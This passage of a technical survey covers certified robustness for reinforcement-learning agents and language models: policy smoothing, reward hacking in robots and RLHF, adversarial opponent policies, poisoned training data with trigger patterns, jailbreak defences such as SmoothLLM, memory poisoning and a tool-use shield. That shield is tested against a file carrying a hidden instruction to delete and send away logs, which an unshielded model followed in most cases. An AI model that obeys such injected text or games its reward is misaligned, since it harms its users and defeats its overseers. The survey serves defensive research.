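These requirements concern faults rather than the deliberate attacks covered by the certificate. Sassofia (2023), a training provider, gives an aviation definition of an outside "event" that explicitly excludes sabotage. An operator who wants an overall rate must therefore estimate how often attacks happen. If an attacker with B = σ interferes in one episode in 1,000, the overall violation rate in the example rises only from 0.1% to about 0.102%. But attackers choose when to strike, so the past frequency of attacks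 is a poor guide to their future frequency.

### What a high certified return can hide

Most published certificates bound the return, which may be a poor guide to how often a policy violates safety constraints. If a delivery robot earns 100 points for each completed trip and loses 10 for knocking someone over on the way, a certified average of 98 points per trip permits it to knock someone over on one trip in five. Li and colleagues' risk-averse certificates give more weight to bad episodes, but a collision still loses the robot only 10 points. Certifying the collision rate separately is better. The same sampled episodes can serve both certificates if each uses half of the permitted error rate.

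That works only for violations someone has defined. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to push the dirt under a rug. Smoothing can help the robot earn this reward more reliably under attack, and a certificate can guarantee a minimum return, but the robot would still be hiding dirt instead of removing it.

This problem, known as reward hacking, also affects language models trained on human feedback. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to score answers, and further training pushes the language model towards high scores. Past some point, the scores keep rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. To reduce reward hacking, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a certified radius in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but apply it to the reward model's parameters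 instead of an agent's observations.

For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer to the other side of the average:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖₂

Here A is the answer's score minus the group average, h is the list of features that the last layer uses to score the answer, and h̄ is its average over the group. The method multiplies each answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε now stands for an assumed error in the last layer. If A = 0.2 and ‖h − h̄‖₂ = 4, the radius Δ is 0.2/4 = 0.05, and with ε = 0.02 the answer keeps 60% of its influence.

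The resulting language models beat those from other methods in most settings on two benchmarks. The calculation involves no attacker and no smoothing noise. A large radius doesn't show that the score is right, because a reward model that scores long answers far above correct ones would have large radii for its mistakes.

A certificate also depends on where its episodes come from, and the experiments on smoothed agents all use simulators. If a driving agent crashes in 0.1% of simulated trips but in 1% of real ones, because the simulator does not include wet leaves, the correct limit on its crash rate at B = σ is 9.2% instead of 1.8%. The theorem would also apply to the real car, but 10,000 one-hour drives would take over a year of continuous driving, and a change of tyres or road layout could outdate the result.

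### Attacks that the budget leaves out

An ℓ2 budget describes small changes to many numbers well, but most physical attacks look different. A sticker that covers 10 × 10 pixels of one frame and changes each by half the brightness range has an ℓ2 length of 5. At σ = 0.1 that is 50σ, far beyond any useful certificate. Oil on the road has an ℓ2 length of zero because it doesn't perturb the camera image, but it changes how the car moves, and policy smoothing doesn't cover such changes.

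An opponent can also win using only legal moves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker usually cannot edit another agent's inputs. For example, a pedestrian can step into a car's view but can't alter arbitrary pixels in its camera image. They tested what such an attacker can do in games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The researchers kept the runner's trained policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% of the runner's training time.

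The new blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain this, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1%. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker's position with fixed values, the runner won 99% of games against the new blocker. But it lost 78% of games to a normal blocker, so hiding the opponent is a weak defence.

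The runner's observations were all accurate. A smoothing certificate treats the opponent as part of the environment, and the sampled episodes include only opponents that researchers chose. A new opponent changes the distribution of unattacked episodes, just as moving from a simulator to a real road does. Further training against the blocker protected the runner from that blocker, but repeating the attack produced a new one that beat the runner.

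Attackers may also tamper with the data an agent learns from. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies agents trained on recorded trajectories, some of which an attacker may have added, removed or replaced. It divides the trajectories into groups, trains one network on each group, and chooses every action by a vote of the networks. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one network. If 35 of 50 networks vote to brake and 15 to accelerate, adding or removing up to nine trajectories cannot change the decision. Replacing a trajectory counts as one removal and one addition. To bound the return, COPA searches through every action that could win the vote after poisoning, much as CROP-LoRE does for perturbed observations.

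COPA's certificate assumes clean observations during play, so it doesn't replace smoothing. A smoothing certificate is valid even for a poisoned agent, because it is computed from the trained agent's behaviour. But poisoned data could teach an agent to accelerate whenever a yellow square appears. If the square is too large for the perturbation budget and never appears in the sampled episodes, the agent can have an excellent certificate and still accelerate when it sees the square.

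### Combining certificates with other safeguards

A narrow guarantee is still useful despite these gaps. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, argue that worst-case robustness gives the strongest possible guarantee within a specified threat model, since no attack in that model can succeed, however good the attack algorithm. For small perturbations, such a guarantee ends the cycle of defences and attacks that Athalye and colleagues documented, and defenders can work on threats that the certificate leaves out.

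Other safeguards can cover some of those threats. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that check each proposed command and, if necessary, correct it using a certified backup controller. Such a filter limits the effect of a bad command whatever caused it. Another safeguard is a runtime monitor such as *ProbGuard* (2025), which models an agent's run as a random sequence of states and actions and uses probabilistic predictions to warn of problems before they occur.

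Policy smoothing can also certify a system that includes a filter. One runs the noisy episodes with the filter on and counts the remaining violations. If the filter cuts the unattacked rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the limit falls from 1.8% to 0.33% at B = σ, and from 14% to 4.3% at B = 2σ. Establishing a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation. The filter must use either the same noisy observations as the agent or a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. If it used perturbed images without noise, a tiny change might switch it off, and the theorem would no longer apply.

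### Smoothing text prompts and robot commands

Agents built on language models take in text, which has no natural ℓ2 ball because adding 0.1 to a word is meaningless. Changing even one word can reverse an instruction. Noise can be added to the numerical vectors that represent words inside the network, but an attacker types whole words, and most points between those vectors don't correspond to any text. Certificates for text therefore usually cover up to a given number of edited characters or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

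SmoothLLM, an early defence of this kind, targets jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden answers. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. The formal certificate, set out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning it fails once at least k characters of its added text have changed. If the attack has a 70% chance of failing in each copy, there is a 95% chance that it fails in at least half of ten copies.

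The guarantee assumes something about how the attack responds to edits, so it does not cover every attack of a given size. For example, it does not cover an attack whose wording still works after random typos. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the strict threshold with a probabilistic one, which allows some attacks to succeed even after k changes. This assumption is more plausible, but the guarantee still depends on how the attack responds to edits.

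Chen and colleagues do not need this assumption. They certify safety detectors, which label a prompt as harmful or harmless, by replacing random tokens and averaging the detector's output. As in the proof for images, they look for the worst possible detector. For text, this search is a knapsack problem, in which one fills a fixed capacity with the items that have the lowest total value. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 substituted tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, it covered an average of 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only text added at the end. Neither result covers a prompt rewritten from scratch.

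Agents with long-term memory need another kind of attack budget. In *SMSR* (2026), the attacker controls a limited number of memory entries that the agent might retrieve, and the certificate adapts a method that randomly hides parts of the input. One poisoned entry can have effects for a long time because later users' sessions draw on the same memory.

Gaussian smoothing works more directly on image inputs. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the text fixed, add noise to the image, and sort the model's answers into classes. For a service robot, the classes are commands such as "base-forward" and "gripper-open", so Cohen and colleagues' radius applies to the most common command. For a chatbot, a second model classifies each answer as harmful or not.

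The second model makes mistakes, which Seferis and colleagues include in the calculation. If its error rate is e and it labels a share q of the answers harmless, they estimate the true share as

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If q exceeds one half, q itself is also a proven safe lower bound, even when e is unknown. Both results assume that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. A judge that missed 20% of harmful answers but made no other errors would label 60% of answers harmless when the true share was 50%, and the certificate would be too large.

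Seferis and colleagues certify one response at a time. Policy smoothing could extend certification to a robot's whole task by treating the text instruction as part of the environment. The certificate would then cover small image perturbations but not changes to the instruction.

Some language-model agents exchange numbers, so an ℓ2 ball can be defined around their messages. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), each agent has a position between 0 and 1, and the group tries to agree on a common one. The theorem guarantees that an agent's most likely range of answers stays the same under small changes to the reported positions. But the agents act on an average of several answers after removing the extremes, and this average may fall outside that range. For example, if 60% of answers are 0.1 and 40% are 0.9,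 the average is near 0.4, which may be outside both the range containing 0.1 and the range containing 0.9. The theorem also covers only one decision, and the claim that stable decisions make the group reliable rests on an informal argument.

### Certificates for whole conversations and tasks

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to certify that a whole conversation stays safe. They model the conversation as a "state-adversarial" decision process, which Zhang and colleagues introduced for agents under attack. If each turn stays safe with probability at least 95%, whatever happened before, then 20 turns all stay safe with probability at least 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. To improve on this bound, they group similar conversations into clusters and estimate separately how safe it is to stay in a cluster and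 to move between clusters. They also assume "safety persistence", meaning that on each turn a safe conversation has at least a fixed probability of keeping most of its distance from unsafe ones.

With up to five character edits per message, the bound for GPT-4o was 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. The bound for the older LLaMA-2 fell from 0.36 for five turns to 0.02 for twenty. Even the highest of these bounds, 0.55, allows a harmful answer in up to 45% of five-turn conversations.

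The figures are also weaker than certificates based on Gaussian noise. The clusters come from 500 safe conversations and may not include the states an attacker would seek out. Persistence must hold in every safe state, which sampling cannot establish. The LLaMA-2 results are also inconsistent with the printed formula, under which combining clusters with persistence can never give a higher bound than clusters alone. The reported values for five turns are 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for clusters alone.

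Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, certify a whole task without smoothing. Their shield stands between a language model and the tools it can use, such as commands to write or delete files. It describes the situation by a few yes-or-no facts, for example whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation. Logs of earlier tasks show how often each tool call leads from one situation to another. The method then works as follows:

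1. For each situation and tool call, it computes a range of outcome probabilities consistent with the logs. A call with too little data could have any outcome that the engineers consider possible.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the highest probability of irreversible harm that any sequence of permitted calls could cause.
3. It forbids calls one at a time until this probability is below a chosen limit. Stopping and handing over to a human is always allowed.

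If 100 calls each have two possible outcomes and 4,000 observations, the worst case at 95% confidence across all the calls moves about 3.2 percentage points of probability to the more dangerous outcome. The result holds for every model that makes only the calls the shield permits, however an attacker has manipulated it. The proof already covers the most harmful choice of permitted calls, so it does not require measuring the size of a malicious text.

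Baheri and Wei tested the shield in a simulated file system with tasks of up to ten tool calls. In 39 of every 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete production logs and send them away. Without the shield, a 7-billion-parameter model followed the instruction in 31 of the 39 cases. The shield blocked every deletion, and the model completed its normal task as often as before. Across seven controllers and 1,050 episodes, no shielded agent caused harm, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% at 95% confidence.

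The shield bounds harm but does not make the agent competent, and the smallest model never completed the task with or without it. The guarantee holds only if the environment, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same, and if the yes-or-no facts capture everything that affects what a tool call does next. Baheri and Wei's statistical test can catch some omissions, but not a dependence that never shows up in the logs. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test found a problem in 4 of the 7 combinations of situation and call that had enough data.
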